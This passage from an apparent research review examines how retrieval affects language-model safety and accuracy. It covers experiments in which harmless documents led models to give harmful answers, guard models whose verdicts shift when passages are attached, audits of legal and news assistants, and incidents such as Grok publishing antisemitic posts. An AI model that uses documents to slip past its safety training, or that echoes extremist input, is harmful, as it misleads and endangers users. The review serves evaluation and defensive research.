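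An and colleagues found two ways in which harmless documents led to unsafe answers. Sometimes the model repurposed the information, for example by turning a text on how to counter climate-change denial into a speech promoting denial. Sometimes it added harmful details from its training, despite an instruction to use only the documents. An and colleagues suspect that safety training carries over poorly because it mostly involves questions without documents, whereas retrieval requires the model to synthesize sources. Differences between the instructions in the two conditions could also explain part of the effect.

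Retrieval can make some attacks easier and others less effective. When An and colleagues optimised adversarial prompts against Llama-3-8B without retrieval, most of those prompts stopped working once retrieval was turned on. A safety test without retrieval can therefore overestimate or underestimate the safety of a system that uses it.

#### Separating the documents from the topic

In *RAG-Safety-Bench*, Indira Saravanan and Fraser (2026) put 346 harmful questions to five open models under four conditions: no documents, documents that included the answer, documents on the same topic without the answer, and random harmless documents. They placed the documents directly in the prompt, so search quality could not affect the results. The table shows how often each model gave the harmful information correctly.

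| Model | No documents | Answer included | Same topic, no answer | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 25.7% | 74.9% | 8.7% | 2.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.4% | 41.3% | 4.3% | 0.3% |
| Ministral 3 8B | 26.0% | 90.7% | 18.8% | 0.9% |
| Phi-4 14B | 10.4% | 41.0% | 12.7% | 3.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 15.9% | 82.9% | 17.3% | 2.3% |

Three guard models also classified each response as harmful or not, by majority vote. The harm rates were lower than these accuracy figures, but they were also highest for every model when the documents included the answer. All the documents came from Wikipedia, so even a reputable collection can supply harmful information.

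Models behaved most safely when given random documents, which counts against the idea that any long prompt weakens a model's safety training. But part of this safety came from models replying that the documents did not cover the question. Such a reply offers little protection, because it depends on the answer being absent from the documents.

Adding documents on the same topic left harm rates about the same or lower for Gemma, Llama and Ministral, but raised them slightly for Phi-4 and clearly for Qwen. One Qwen response included a note that the documents lacked the requested information, followed by the information itself. An and colleagues had seen other models do the same. The benchmark results therefore only partly confirm their finding that harmless documents make models less safe.

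The studies may disagree because they used different models and questions. Another possible reason is that An and colleagues classed a document as harmful only if two automated judges agreed. They found this rule effective on a sample they reviewed by hand, but it could still have missed some documents with usable harmful information. Indira Saravanan and Fraser tested only small models, ran the benchmark once and found only moderate to substantial agreement among their three guards (Cohen's kappa between 0.47 and 0.66).

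Models that run their own searches show a similar decline in safety. In *SafeSearch* (2025), the safest model's rate of harmful output rose from 1.9% to 11.2% when it worked as a search agent. Simple systems that retrieve documents for every question were typically less safe than the agents. *Safety Degradation in AI Agents* (2025) found that retrieval lowered safety scores in Gemma models from 1 billion to 27 billion parameters. These results describe whole systems, so they are weaker evidence on whether the harm came from the documents or from how the model used them.

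### How retrieved text changes a guard's verdict

Retrieval can also disrupt output moderation. In *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?*, She, Peterson and colleagues (2025) had five guardrails judge 6,795 harmful requests twice, once alone and once with five Wikipedia passages attached. The guardrails also judged about 54,000 answers from eight models, each with and without the passages in view. Because the answer itself stayed the same, a reliable guardrail should have given the same verdict both times.

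| | Requests | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| Verdicts that changed, average of five guards | 10.9% | 8.4% |
| Range across the guards | 3–24% | 5–15% |
| Changes that made a correct verdict wrong | 72% | 64% |

The 64% comes from 150 changed verdicts that She and colleagues labelled by hand, so it is less certain than the 72%.

Llama Guard 4 was the least stable on requests. It changed 24% of its verdicts, and about 90% of those changes were for the worse, so its miss rate rose by roughly 19 percentage points. But on answers it was the most stable of the three Llama Guard models. GPT-oss-20B, an OpenAI model that the researchers prompted to act as a guard, was among the most stable on requests but changed about 15% of its verdicts on answers. A developer would therefore have to test a guard separately on requests and on answers.

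The passages tended to shift verdicts on requests towards "safe". When She and colleagues repeated the test with 1,569 harmless requests, many chosen because they sound alarming, about 14% of verdicts changed, and two-thirds of those changes corrected a false alarm. The effect resembles that of a more lenient threshold that the developer did not choose. Verdicts on answers moved in both directions, and 46.5% of the changes in the hand-labelled sample were from safe to unsafe.

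A single passage caused most of the instability, and adding more made it only slightly worse. Random, irrelevant passages also changed many verdicts. Two attempted remedies helped little. Setting GPT-oss-120B to reason for longer reduced the share of changed verdicts by about 0.5 percentage points on requests and 1.5 on answers. Telling the guards to ignore the passages reduced the number of changes in several cases, but for four of the five guards, a larger share of the remaining changes on requests were errors.

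A simpler option is to leave retrieved passages out of the guard's input, as in the comparison condition. A groundedness check needs those passages, so a system that uses both checks would have to give them different inputs. Leaving the passages out would keep the guard's verdicts stable but would not correct its ordinary errors. *Relevance as a Vulnerability* (Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy, 2026) found that harmful answers remained more common with web retrieval even when Llama Guard screened both requests and answers.

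### Varying retrieval and temperature together

Two medical studies varied retrieval and temperature in the same experiment. In *Graph retrieval augmented large language models*, three GPT models diagnosed rare genetic diseases at six temperatures from 0 to 1. With retrieval, the standard deviation of their accuracy across temperatures was 54% lower on average. This fits how temperature works, since changing it has less effect on the choice of token when a document makes the right token much more likely than the alternatives.

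*Case-matched retrieval improves textual alignment of LLM-generated radiology impressions* reports a compatible result for GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B. The models wrote the summary section of radiology reports with or without similar past cases as examples. Both did best at a temperature of 0 with ten retrieved examples, and the advantage of retrieval generally grew as the temperature rose. The scores measured similarity to reference text rather than medical accuracy.

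No published experiment appears to vary retrieval, temperature and output moderation together. *Grounded Optimization* crosses temperature with a stack of checks but has no retrieval, while Levy and colleagues vary retrieval and checks but not temperature. With two settings for each method, a full comparison would need only eight conditions. Cost is unlikely to be the obstacle, since Levy and colleagues spent about $5,200 on their entire study. The experiment would have to use models that still accept a temperature setting and include both harmful questions and ordinary factual ones. It could test whether a lower temperature prevents some of the harmful answers that retrieval introduces or just makes the same ones recur.

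## Audits of products in use and a randomized trial with users

Most people use these methods through products whose sellers keep the workings private. Researchers can still audit these products by grading their output on test cases. Audits of legal research tools, AI assistants that answer questions about the news, and moderation services have all found frequent errors. Results for retrieval were more favourable in a randomized trial, where law students who used a retrieval-based tool worked faster than students without AI and had roughly as many hallucinations in their finished work.

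### The 2024 audit of legal research tools

LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, the owner of Westlaw, have long dominated legal research in the United States. In late 2023 and early 2024, both launched chatbots that retrieve material from their own databases. LexisNexis advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations". A Thomson Reuters executive said in an interview that retrieval "dramatically reduces hallucinations to nearly zero". Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucination-Free?*, found no clear evidence for these claims and tested three of the products.

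They assembled 202 questions and registered them publicly on March 22, 2024, before running the tests, so they could not favour questions the tools got wrong. Eighty were general research questions, including some from bar exams. Another 70 concerned recent changes in the law or differences between jurisdictions, and 30 asked for simple facts, such as who wrote an opinion. The other 22 had a false premise, such as one asking for a case establishing that a pedestrian can commit theft by absorbing sunlight that would otherwise fall on solar panels.

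People with legal expertise graded every answer by hand. They counted an answer as hallucinated if it contained a false statement or cited a source, even a real one, that did not support what it said. An answer was incomplete if the tool refused, missed the point of the question or gave no sources for its main claims. An answer counted as accurate only if it was correct and properly sourced. Another grader independently scored 48 of the answers and agreed with the original grades on 85.4% of them (Cohen's kappa 0.77).

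This standard is stricter than faithfulness. If a tool retrieves a case from the wrong state and summarises it accurately, the answer is faithful to its documents, but Magesh and colleagues would still count it as hallucinated.

| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% |
| Ask Practical Law AI (Thomson Reuters) | 20% | 62% | 17% |

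GPT-4, answering without any documents, hallucinated on 43% of the questions, according to LLRX's review of studies, *What the Science Says About Hallucinations in Legal Research* (2026). All three retrieval products hallucinated less often, but none had a rate close to zero. With 202 questions, a rate of 17% has a margin of error of about 5 percentage points either way.

Ask Practical Law AI searches guides written by Thomson Reuters's own lawyers, not the full body of cases and statutes. It matched Lexis+ AI's hallucination rate only because it gave so few complete answers. With incomplete answers excluded, the hallucination rate was about 21% for Lexis+ AI, 44% for Westlaw and 45% for Ask Practical Law AI. When the two Thomson Reuters products did answer, their answers were not significantly more trustworthy than GPT-4's.

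Westlaw's answers were also the longest, which gave them more chances to include an error. They averaged 350 words, compared with 219 for Lexis+ AI and 175 for Ask Practical Law AI.

#### Where the errors came from

The products list the documents they retrieve, so Magesh and colleagues could compare those documents with the answers and work out likely causes of the hallucinations. Many hallucinations had more than one likely cause, so the columns do not add up to 100%.

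| Contributing cause | Lexis+ AI | Westlaw | Ask Practical Law AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| The search missed the most relevant sources | 47% | 20% | 34% |
| The source did not apply to the question | 38% | 23% | 34% |
| The model misread or misused the source | 28% | 61% | 49% |
| The model accepted the user's mistake | 6% | 0% | 3% |

Lexis+ AI's most common problem was its search. When asked for notable opinions by Luther A. Wilgarten, a fictional judge, it gave a real case decided by a different judge. The search may have returned that case because the plaintiff's name was William Luther.

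A source can also be on topic but have no legal force. Lexis+ AI described a California rule on vehicle searches as current law and cited as support the case that had overturned it. An ordinary search tool ranks text by similarity, and a decision that overturns a rule discusses that rule at length.

Westlaw more often retrieved useful documents and then misstated their contents. In one answer, it reported a US Supreme Court ruling on collateral for fraudulent loans as the opposite of what the court had decided, an error that better search would not have prevented.

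Westlaw also repeated some rules from overturned cases without citing those cases. Magesh and colleagues suspect that the product writes its answer, then adds citations and leaves out any case flagged as no longer good law. If they are right, this safeguard against bad citations left the false statement in the answer and removed the reference that could have alerted the user.

### The vendors' replies

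Thomson Reuters had refused three requests for access to Westlaw AI-Assisted Research, so the first version of the audit covered only the company's smaller product. LawNext's *Stanford Will Augment Its Study Finding That AI Legal Research Tools Hallucinate* (2024) pointed out that this was unfair, because the executive's "nearly zero" remark had been about the product the researchers had not tested. Thomson Reuters then granted access, and Westlaw AI-Assisted Research had the highest hallucination rate of the three products.

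LexisNexis told Artificial Lawyer that its own data suggested a much lower hallucination rate than the Stanford study had found (*Stanford GenAI Study Debacle*, 2024). In *Stanford Study Finds Lexis+ AI Provides Accurate Responses*, the company said it had never promised perfection, only that its linked citations would be free of hallucinations. A tool could keep that promise even if the real cases it linked to were irrelevant to its answers.

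Thomson Reuters gave a more substantial reply. Mike Dahn, the head of Westlaw product management, wrote that AI-Assisted Research was about 90% accurate in internal tests on hundreds of real research questions. Two lawyers graded each answer, and a more senior lawyer settled disagreements. Dahn suggested that the audit had found more errors because it included types of question that customers rarely or never ask.

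That objection is fair, and Magesh and colleagues accept part of it. They deliberately chose difficult questions because lawyers most need research when the law is unsettled, and they do not present their rates as estimates for everyday use. But difficulty does not fully explain the hallucination rates, which were also high on general questions such as those from bar exams. The 90% figure is harder to assess because Dahn's reply omits the test questions and the criteria for accuracy. An answer with the right conclusion and a bad citation might have passed.

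The two sides also disagree about how much harm a bad citation does. Dahn (2024), in *How Harmful Are Errors in AI Research Results?*, argues that a wrong reference in a correct answer does little harm, because a lawyer who opens the source will notice. Magesh and colleagues consider such errors potentially more dangerous than invented cases, because a search is enough to expose an invented case, but the user has to read and understand a real one to notice the error. Which view is right depends on how carefully the user reads the source.

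Dahn concedes that reading the cited sources will not always expose an answer that is entirely wrong, and that every answer would need checking even if only 1% had errors. Customers had by then asked the product more than 1.5 million questions, so a 10% error rate would mean about 150,000 inaccurate answers.

### Later tests of legal tools

In July 2025, the evaluation company Vals AI put 200 questions from law firms to three specialist legal products (Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage), to ChatGPT and to practising lawyers who could use any research tool except generative AI. Lawyers and law librarians graded the answers without knowing who or what had written them. Accuracy counted for 50% of the overall score, quality of sources for 40% and presentation for 10%.

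In Vals AI's *VLAIR* (2025), three legal AI products and ChatGPT scored 74% to 78% overall, and the lawyers scored 69%. On accuracy alone, the legal products scored 78% to 81% and ChatGPT scored 80%. The legal products scored an average of 6 points higher than ChatGPT on sources. ChatGPT searched the web by default, so all four products used some form of retrieval. The result suggests that a general chatbot with search can match a specialist tool on accuracy, but not that retrieval is unnecessary.

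Graders could give partial credit, so an accuracy score of 80% does not mean that one answer in five was hallucinated. They sometimes gave ChatGPT partial points when it reported that it could not find the relevant judgment and answered from memory. Magesh and colleagues would have graded such an answer as hallucinated if it contained anything false, and as incomplete if it was right but had no sources.

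The choice of products was also not neutral, because Vals AI lets vendors withdraw before publication. Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Legal AI Research Eval* (2025) reported that at least one major vendor took the test and then kept its results private. Vendors with poor scores have the most reason to withdraw, so the published results may overstate how well the industry's products perform. Legal IT Insider's *Vals AI’s benchmarking report for legal research is out* noted that all the market leaders were missing. At least one of the tested companies is also a Vals AI customer.

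In *Benchmarking Legal RAG*, Afane, Hariri and colleagues (2026) tested the market leaders again, with a harder task. Both companies now sell tools that compare the law in all 50 states, a job that can take lawyers weeks. The test had 1,647 yes-or-no questions about state unemployment insurance, with reference answers from a survey that government lawyers spend about six months compiling. Precision and recall in the next table refer to "yes" answers.

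| System | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Westlaw AI | 58% | 50% | 91% |
| Lexis+ AI | 64% | 69% | 29% |
| Best standard retrieval system from earlier work | 66% | 57% | 81% |
| STARA, a research tool for statutes | 83% | 76% | 87% |
| STARA, after corrections to the reference answers | 92% | 94% | 89% |

The two commercial tools failed in opposite ways. Westlaw found nearly every relevant law but was wrong in half of the cases where it answered "yes". For example, it answered that Alaska can deduct food-stamp debts from unemployment benefits, based on provisions about child support and other ways of recovering the debts. Lexis+ AI missed more than two-thirds of the laws it should have found. When Afane and colleagues asked it about three states at once instead of all 50, half of the 24 answers they compared changed, and accuracy on those questions rose from 66% to 83%.

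The comparison has some weaknesses. Several of the researchers had helped to build STARA. Westlaw's tool accepts only 300 characters per question, so it received much less context than the others. The reference answers were also incomplete. Of the 181 cases in which STARA seemed to have wrongly answered "yes", 135 turned out to be laws that the government lawyers had missed. The researchers corrected only STARA's results for this, so the commercial tools' scores may be slightly too low. Westlaw's score is unlikely to be far too low, because only 5 of the 47 apparent false positives they checked were real laws.

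All the systems in the table use retrieval, yet their accuracy ranges from 58% to 92%. STARA keeps each provision together with the definitions, cross-references and parent sections it depends on, then uses a language model to classify the provision as relevant or not. The full test took days, whereas vendors of the commercial tools promise results in minutes.

These tests do not form a trend. None of them repeated the 202 questions from 2024, and *From Process to Evidence* (2026) points out that studies of legal AI generally measure different tasks, each at a single moment. The tests also grade different things, and a yes-or-no test cannot detect a bad citation when the answer is right. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) argues that graders should check whether the cited authority supports each claim for the relevant jurisdiction, date and court.

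Results for US law may not hold elsewhere. LLRX describes a study that asked general-purpose models about the same legal scenarios in three cities. The hallucination rate was 45% for Los Angeles, 55% for London and 61% for Sydney.

### AI assistants and the news

The largest audit of answers about the news is *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), by the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC. Journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries graded more than 3,000 answers in 14 languages from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. They found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers. The most common fault was sourcing, with missing, misleading or incorrect attributions in 31% of answers. Major accuracy errors, including invented details and outdated information, appeared in 20%. Gemini had the highest rate of significant problems, at 76% of its answers, mostly because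 of poor sourcing.

The 45% covers more than hallucinations, since the journalists also marked answers down for missing context and for failing to separate opinion from fact. The audit did not test the same assistants without search, and they would probably have done much worse on recent events. It does show that assistants can have a source and still fail to use it properly in fields other than law.

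### Commercial moderation services

Many companies buy moderation as a service, without access to the model behind it. *Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025) audited five such services: OpenAI's moderation endpoint, Google's Perspective and Natural Language services, Microsoft's Azure Content Moderator and Amazon Comprehend. The audit consisted of three experiments with text from four existing datasets and about five million queries.

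They defined hate speech as speech that discriminates against people because of a group they belong to, whether or not it contains a slur. The services often relied on words that name a group, such as "black", to decide whether text was hateful. This would explain why the services both flagged harmless text and missed hateful text.

All five services missed too much implicit hate speech, which conveys its message through stereotypes, irony or coded language. One example from the research literature links the amount of melanin in people's skin to their worth, without naming a group or using a slur. The services were especially likely to miss implicit attacks on LGBTQIA+ people.

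The moderation services also blocked too much harmless text about Black, Jewish, Muslim and LGBTQIA+ people. They wrongly flagged counter-speech, in which someone answers or condemns a hateful remark and may repeat some of its words. They made the same mistake with reclaimed slurs, which members of a group use among themselves. OpenAI's and Amazon's services did slightly better than the rest but shared these faults.

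The audit used text from research datasets, so it does not measure how often such errors occur on a real platform. It is still relevant to chatbots because developers use some of the same services to screen AI output. An answer that explains why a phrase is racist contains the kind of words these services tend to flag. Hartmann and colleagues recommend that providers give customers better guidance on setting thresholds, but better thresholds would not help a service distinguish an insult from a reply to one.

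### A randomized trial with law students

Audits grade a tool's output, but Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Powered Lawyering*, graded the work people produced with a tool. They asked upper-level law students at the universities of Minnesota and Michigan to complete six assignments typical of junior lawyers' work, such as drafting a persuasive letter or analysing a complaint. The students used Vincent AI (a legal tool with retrieval), o1-preview (an OpenAI reasoning model without retrieval) or no AI.

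The researchers randomly divided the students into three groups that rotated through the conditions. One group did the first assignment without AI, the second with Vincent AI and the third with o1-preview, then repeated the cycle. Because every student worked under all three conditions, and every assignment was done under all three, stronger students or easier assignments are unlikely to explain the results.

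According to the AEA RCT Registry entry *The Impact of Specialized AI tools for Lawyering Tasks* (2024), law professors graded the students' work from 1 to 7 for accuracy, analysis, organization, clarity and professionalism. The researchers measured productivity by dividing quality by the working time students reported. The trial ran from October 1 to November 4, 2024, but the researchers registered it only in December, so the registration, unlike that of the legal audit, could not rule out that they chose what to measure after seeing the data.

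The journal version reports productivity gains of 50% to 130% in five of the six assignments. More detailed figures come from the March 2025 working paper, as summarised in LawNext's *Another New Study of Legal AI* (2025).

| Result in the working paper | Vincent AI | o1-preview |
|---|---|---|
| Improvement in quality (four of six assignments) | 8–15% | 10–28% |
| Reduction in time (five of six assignments) | 14–37% | 12–28% |
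| Increase in productivity | 38–115% | 34–140% |
| Hallucinations in all assignments | 3 | 11 |

Most of the improvement in quality was in clarity, organization and professionalism. The reasoning model, o1-preview, also improved the depth of legal analysis in three assignments. Evidence that either tool made the work more accurate was mixed. The clearest gain in accuracy came from o1-preview on an assignment that didn't need retrieval, because students were analysing a single document they had been given.

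According to an abstract of an earlier version of *AI-Powered Lawyering*, work done with Vincent AI contained roughly as many hallucinations as unaided work. The journal version also concludes that the tool avoids adding hallucinations. vLex, the company that made the tool, announced in *Ready for Primetime* (2025) that Vincent AI hallucinated less than the students did on their own.

The counts are too small for that kind of claim. The working paper had 127 participants, so there were about 254 assignments in each condition if everyone finished. That works out at about 1.2 hallucinations per 100 assignments with Vincent AI and 4.3 with o1-preview. If the two tools were equally prone to hallucination, 14 hallucinations would still split at least as unevenly as 3 and 11 about 6% of the time. The difference between the tools is therefore suggestive, and a difference of one or two between Vincent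 AI and unaided work would mean nothing. The trial could easily have missed a doubling of such a low rate. (The journal version may include a few more students. Clio's *Is AI Accurate Enough for Legal Work?*, from the company that now sells Vincent, gives the number as 137.)

Two law firms and the two law schools funded the trial. OpenAI and vLex provided no money but gave the students free access to their products.

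### Why the trial looks better than the audit

The audit found a hallucination rate of 17% to 33%, while the trial found about one hallucination per 100 assignments. Both figures can be right because they measure different things.

The audit graded raw answers, while the trial graded students' finished work. A student could notice that a case did not support an argument and leave it out. If a tool hallucinated on 17% of questions and users caught nine out of ten of those errors, errors would remain in the finished work for 1.7% of questions. This calculation is only an illustration, because the trial's registered outcomes do not include how many errors students found and removed. It also assumes that users check the answers, but courts have sanctioned lawyers who filed invented citations without looking them up.

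The questions also differed. Magesh and colleagues chose difficult points of law, including recently overturned cases and disagreements between courts. The students did a range of typical assignments, at least one of which came with its main document. An assistant that fails on a third of hard research questions may still draft letters reliably.

The audit and the trial probably also defined hallucination differently. The audit counted an answer as a hallucination if it contained any false statement. The trial graded accuracy and counted hallucinations separately, so some mistakes about the law may have lowered a student's accuracy grade without being counted as hallucinations. This reading fits the finding that neither tool consistently improved accuracy.

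Finally, the products and dates differed. The audit tested LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters tools between March and May 2024, and the trial tested Vincent AI the following autumn. Magesh and colleagues noticed that answers, particularly from Lexis+ AI, changed even during their study.

Stanford HAI's *AI on Trial* (2024), a summary by the audit's researchers, warned that having to verify every claim and citation could cancel out the time these tools save. The audit left that question open, and the trial offers some evidence on it. Students saved time on most assignments and still handed in work with few hallucinations. But they reported their own times. They also weren't risking a client's case or a licence to practise, so a careful lawyer might spend longer checking.

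### Why a closed product hides the effect of each method

The audit compared GPT-4 without documents to products with retrieval, but the difference between 43% and 17% does not measure the effect of retrieval alone. Westlaw's tool appears to run on GPT-4, though perhaps not the same version, and neither vendor publishes much about its system. LexisNexis mentions at least five "checkpoints" for each prompt without explaining them in detail. Any of these steps might prevent errors or cause them. The researchers also told GPT-4 not to hedge unless absolutely necessary, to make its answers comparable with those of the legal tools. That instruction may have led it to give some wrong answers where it would otherwise have expressed doubt.

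The trial has the same limitation. Random assignment shows that access to Vincent AI caused the faster work, but not which part of the product was responsible. Vincent AI ran on GPT-4o, a different model from o1-preview, and it also had ready-made prompts and an interface designed for lawyers. To isolate the effect of retrieval, the trial would have needed to include a version of Vincent AI with retrieval switched off.

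Magesh and colleagues note that the same question can produce different answers each time, possibly because of the temperature setting. Users of these products cannot see or change that setting, so audits of this kind cannot establish whether a lower temperature would have helped.

Companies sell moderation services separately from chatbots, so Hartmann and colleagues could test them on their own. Their results therefore don't show how much harmful text would reach users of a chatbot that already refuses most harmful requests.

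Vendors could easily answer these questions by switching retrieval off, changing the temperature or removing a check, and then running the same queries again. They also know what their customers ask, so they could settle the dispute over whether the audit's questions were too hard. Outside researchers can run such tests only on systems they build themselves or on products whose settings they can change, as in the laboratory experiments on retrieval.

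## Incidents and court records

Court rulings, official audits and company statements describe failures that reached users, or nearly did. In the best-documented cases, AI systems gave false answers despite source documents and warnings, and a major chatbot published hateful posts. These records rarely mention the temperature or the filters in use, and they cannot show how often such failures happen.

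*Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) is the best-known early case. Jake Moffatt asked the airline's chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved travellers, and it said customers could claim the discount within 90 days of buying a ticket. The reply linked to a page with the actual rule, which excluded claims made after travel. A tribunal in British Columbia rejected the airline's argument that it was not responsible for the chatbot's answers and awarded Moffatt about C$650 in damages. Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about how the chatbot worked, so the case doesn't show whether it used retrieval, or even a language model.

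### Invented quotations from real cases

In April 2026, the US Court of Appeals for the Sixth Circuit sanctioned a lawyer for filing briefs with false quotations generated by CoCounsel, the AI platform that Thomson Reuters offers with Westlaw. The court had appointed the lawyer, Steven Howe, to represent a man appealing his sentence. According to *United States v. Farris* (2026), Howe had a staff member upload documents from the lower court to CoCounsel, which produced a first draft. He then worked on the draft for six hours without properly checking its citations.

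The judges found three quotations that did not appear in the sources cited, although all three sources were real. The brief also claimed that an earlier ruling had reversed a longer sentence for playing a leading role in a crime, when that ruling had upheld one. The judges were suspicious partly because the file was named "CoCounsel Skill Results". They removed Howe from the case, denied him payment for the appeal, ordered new briefs from another lawyer and referred the matter for possible discipline.

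UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites Farris as an example of a retrieval system that hallucinated. However, the lawyer's own review is the only safeguard that the ruling clearly shows to have failed. The ruling does not state which CoCounsel function produced the draft, whether that function searched Westlaw for cases, or whether any software checked the quotations.

According to the law firm Steptoe, Thomson Reuters opened early access in mid-2026 to a rebuilt CoCounsel that links every citation to a source. Steptoe does not connect the rebuild to Farris. Links in Howe's brief would have opened real documents, so someone would still have had to read them to discover that they did not contain the quotations.

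The tool at fault is harder to identify in *Lacey v. State Farm*, an insurance case in California. A lawyer used AI to outline a brief, and colleagues at a second firm turned the outline into a filing without checking its research. According to the court's sanctions order (C.D. Cal., 2025), about nine of the 27 citations were wrong, and at least two of the cases did not exist. When the retired judge handling the dispute asked about two citations, the lawyers removed those and sent back a brief that still contained about half a dozen AI errors. The judge threw out the briefs and ordered the two firms to pay $31,100.

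The ABA Journal reported that the lawyer said he had used CoCounsel, Westlaw Precision and Google Gemini. Assie (2025), replying for Thomson Reuters in *AI in Legal*, wrote that the company had found no evidence that CoCounsel or Westlaw produced the made-up cases, and attributed the initial research to a public language model. The order does not settle whether either tool produced them. Assie also wrote that Quick Check, a citation checker in Westlaw Precision, identified every faulty quotation. If so, the lawyers had access to a tool that could have caught these quotations but did not use it before filing.

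### Two government chatbots

New York City launched a chatbot in October 2023 to help business owners follow city rules. The city promised "trusted information from more than 2,000 NYC Business web pages", as quoted in The Markup's *Malfunctioning NYC AI chatbot still active* (2024). That implies some form of retrieval, though the city did not explain in its published accounts how the search worked. According to Government Technology, the launch page also carried a warning that answers might be incorrect, harmful or biased.

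Reporters found that New York City's AI chatbot misstated basic rules. The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026) lists some of the errors. The chatbot told employers they could take a cut of their workers' tips and suggested that landlords could discriminate against tenants who pay with housing vouchers. It also told businesses they could refuse cash, which a city law had prohibited since 2020.

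The city added a disclaimer telling users not to treat answers as legal advice, and appeared to limit the questions that the chatbot would answer. New York City's *2024 Compliance Report for Local Law 94 of 2022* lists further changes, including several rounds of prompt tuning, two newer models (GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o), and unspecified "configuration adjustments", which might have included changes to the temperature. The city does not mention any check that compared answers with the source pages.

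After these changes, the New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Office of Technology and Innovation’s MyCity System* found in December 2025 that the chatbot still did not consistently give accurate answers. Zohran Mamdani, the new mayor, called the chatbot "functionally unusable" and a waste of money, and the city had taken it down by February 4, 2026. The public record doesn't show whether the search missed the right pages, the pages were unclear or the model didn't follow them, so it can't show which repair would have worked.

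Alaska's courts caught a similar problem before the public saw it. Their chatbot, AVA, answers questions about probate, the court process for settling a dead person's estate. According to Thomson Reuters, it uses retrieval-augmented generation, and its designers wanted it to use only its own collection of documents. During testing, however, it advised people looking for legal help to try the alumni network of Alaska's law school, which does not exist. Aubrie Souza, a consultant on the project, told NBC News that the team had trouble with hallucinations regardless of the model (*Alaska's court system built an AI chatbot. It didn't go smoothly*, 2026).

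The developer worked to restrict AVA to the relevant probate documents, and the team wrote 91 test questions. Checking the answers by hand took so long that the team cut the list to 15, according to Court Leader's Advantage (2026), a podcast for court managers. (NBC News reports 16.) A system with a true error rate of around 20% could still answer all 15 correctly. The project was planned for three months but took well over a year, and its leaders gave up on matching the help that court staff provide.

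AVA opened to the public in January 2026. The Alaska Court System's *Alaska Virtual Assistant (AVA)* page states that answers draw only on the court's webpages, link to those pages and may contain mistakes. These accounts do not report the temperature setting, the final test results or any automated check on answers.

### Hateful posts from Grok

In July 2025, Grok, the chatbot that xAI runs on the social network X, published antisemitic replies and praised Adolf Hitler. xAI deleted posts and said it had acted to block hate speech before Grok posted it. A few days later, the company blamed a software update that had been active for 16 hours. The update had restored old instructions to match the tone of the posts Grok was answering and not to worry about offending people, which led Grok to echo extremist views in users' posts. xAI removed the old code and promised to publish the new instructions.

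Hateful text got into Grok's answers through the posts it was replying to, which became part of its input, much like the harmful documents that made models less safe in retrieval experiments. xAI's first announcement suggests that screening before publication was either absent or too weak, but the company did not explain which, and it did not disclose the temperature setting.

People still have to decide what to do after a filter detects a problem. The AI Incident Database records that OpenAI's systems reportedly flagged a ChatGPT user's messages about gun violence, and that the company banned the account after a review. OpenAI did not alert the police because it saw no credible and imminent threat. The user was later identified as the suspect in a school shooting in British Columbia in February 2026. This case is not evidence that output filters miss harmful text, because the flagging worked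 and the messages came from the user rather than the model.

### Counting court cases

The largest collection of legal incidents is *AI Hallucination Cases*, a database kept by Damien Charlotin, a French legal scholar and data scientist. It held 2,334 cases in November 2026 (Robert, 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*). Charlotin includes decisions from around the world that discuss the use of AI more than in passing, provided the court found or implied that a party had relied on hallucinated material. An opponent's accusation is normally not enough, though he includes some decisions in which nobody confirmed the use of AI. The database does not try to cover every fake citation.

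The total keeps rising because old cases stay on the list, but the number of cases per quarter fell during 2026, from 462 in the first quarter to 435 in the second and 376 in the third, with 117 recorded so far in the fourth. Charlotin attributes the decline largely to better models and tools.

Some of the decline may be temporary, because cases can take months to reach the database. In mid-May, the database held 1,455 cases. According to the November figures, about 1,406 cases dated from before April. If the May list had been complete, only about 50 cases would have come from the first half of the second quarter. The total for that quarter eventually reached 435, so the figures for the third and fourth quarters will probably grow too.

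The total and quarterly counts can't be converted into an error rate, because nobody knows how many filings used AI. Suppose courts found 400 faulty filings among 100,000 written with AI one year, and 600 among 300,000 the next. The count would rise by half while the rate fell from 0.4% to 0.2%. Courts may also find more errors because judges have learned to look for them.

The number of cases also varies by source. At the start of June 2026, Charlotin listed 1,058 US cases. A few days later, UNC Law Library found that Lexis had attached its warning about unverified citations to 889 cases and Westlaw to 797. A separate British list, *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026), reached 100 in October, but it includes suspected cases as well as confirmed ones.

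The database is also a poor guide to which tools are safest. Vaquill AI (2026), a company that sells legal data, examined the 587 US entries that involved lawyers. In 466 of them, the tool was listed only as "Implied" or "Unidentified". About 57 entries listed ChatGPT or another GPT model, and roughly 30 to 40 listed a product sold to lawyers. These counts can't show whether ChatGPT or the legal products cause more errors per filing without data on how many lawyers use each tool and how carefully they check its work.

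### What case reports can and cannot show

A single well-documented case can disprove a claim that a safeguard always works and reveal a way for errors to occur that test designers had not considered. In Farris, invented quotations from a major legal publisher's product ended up in a federal appeal despite hours of editing by an experienced lawyer. The New York audit shows that one chatbot remained unreliable despite newer models and a large collection of official pages. Grok's failure arose through the operator's own instructions, so testing the model alone could have missed it.

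Reports of this kind include only the failures that somebody noticed and made public. New York's small-business agency received 16 questions or complaints about the city's whole business website in 2024, the year reporters published the chatbot's false answers. An error in a court filing is more likely to be exposed than the same error in a private memo, because a judge and an opposing lawyer both have reasons to check the filing.

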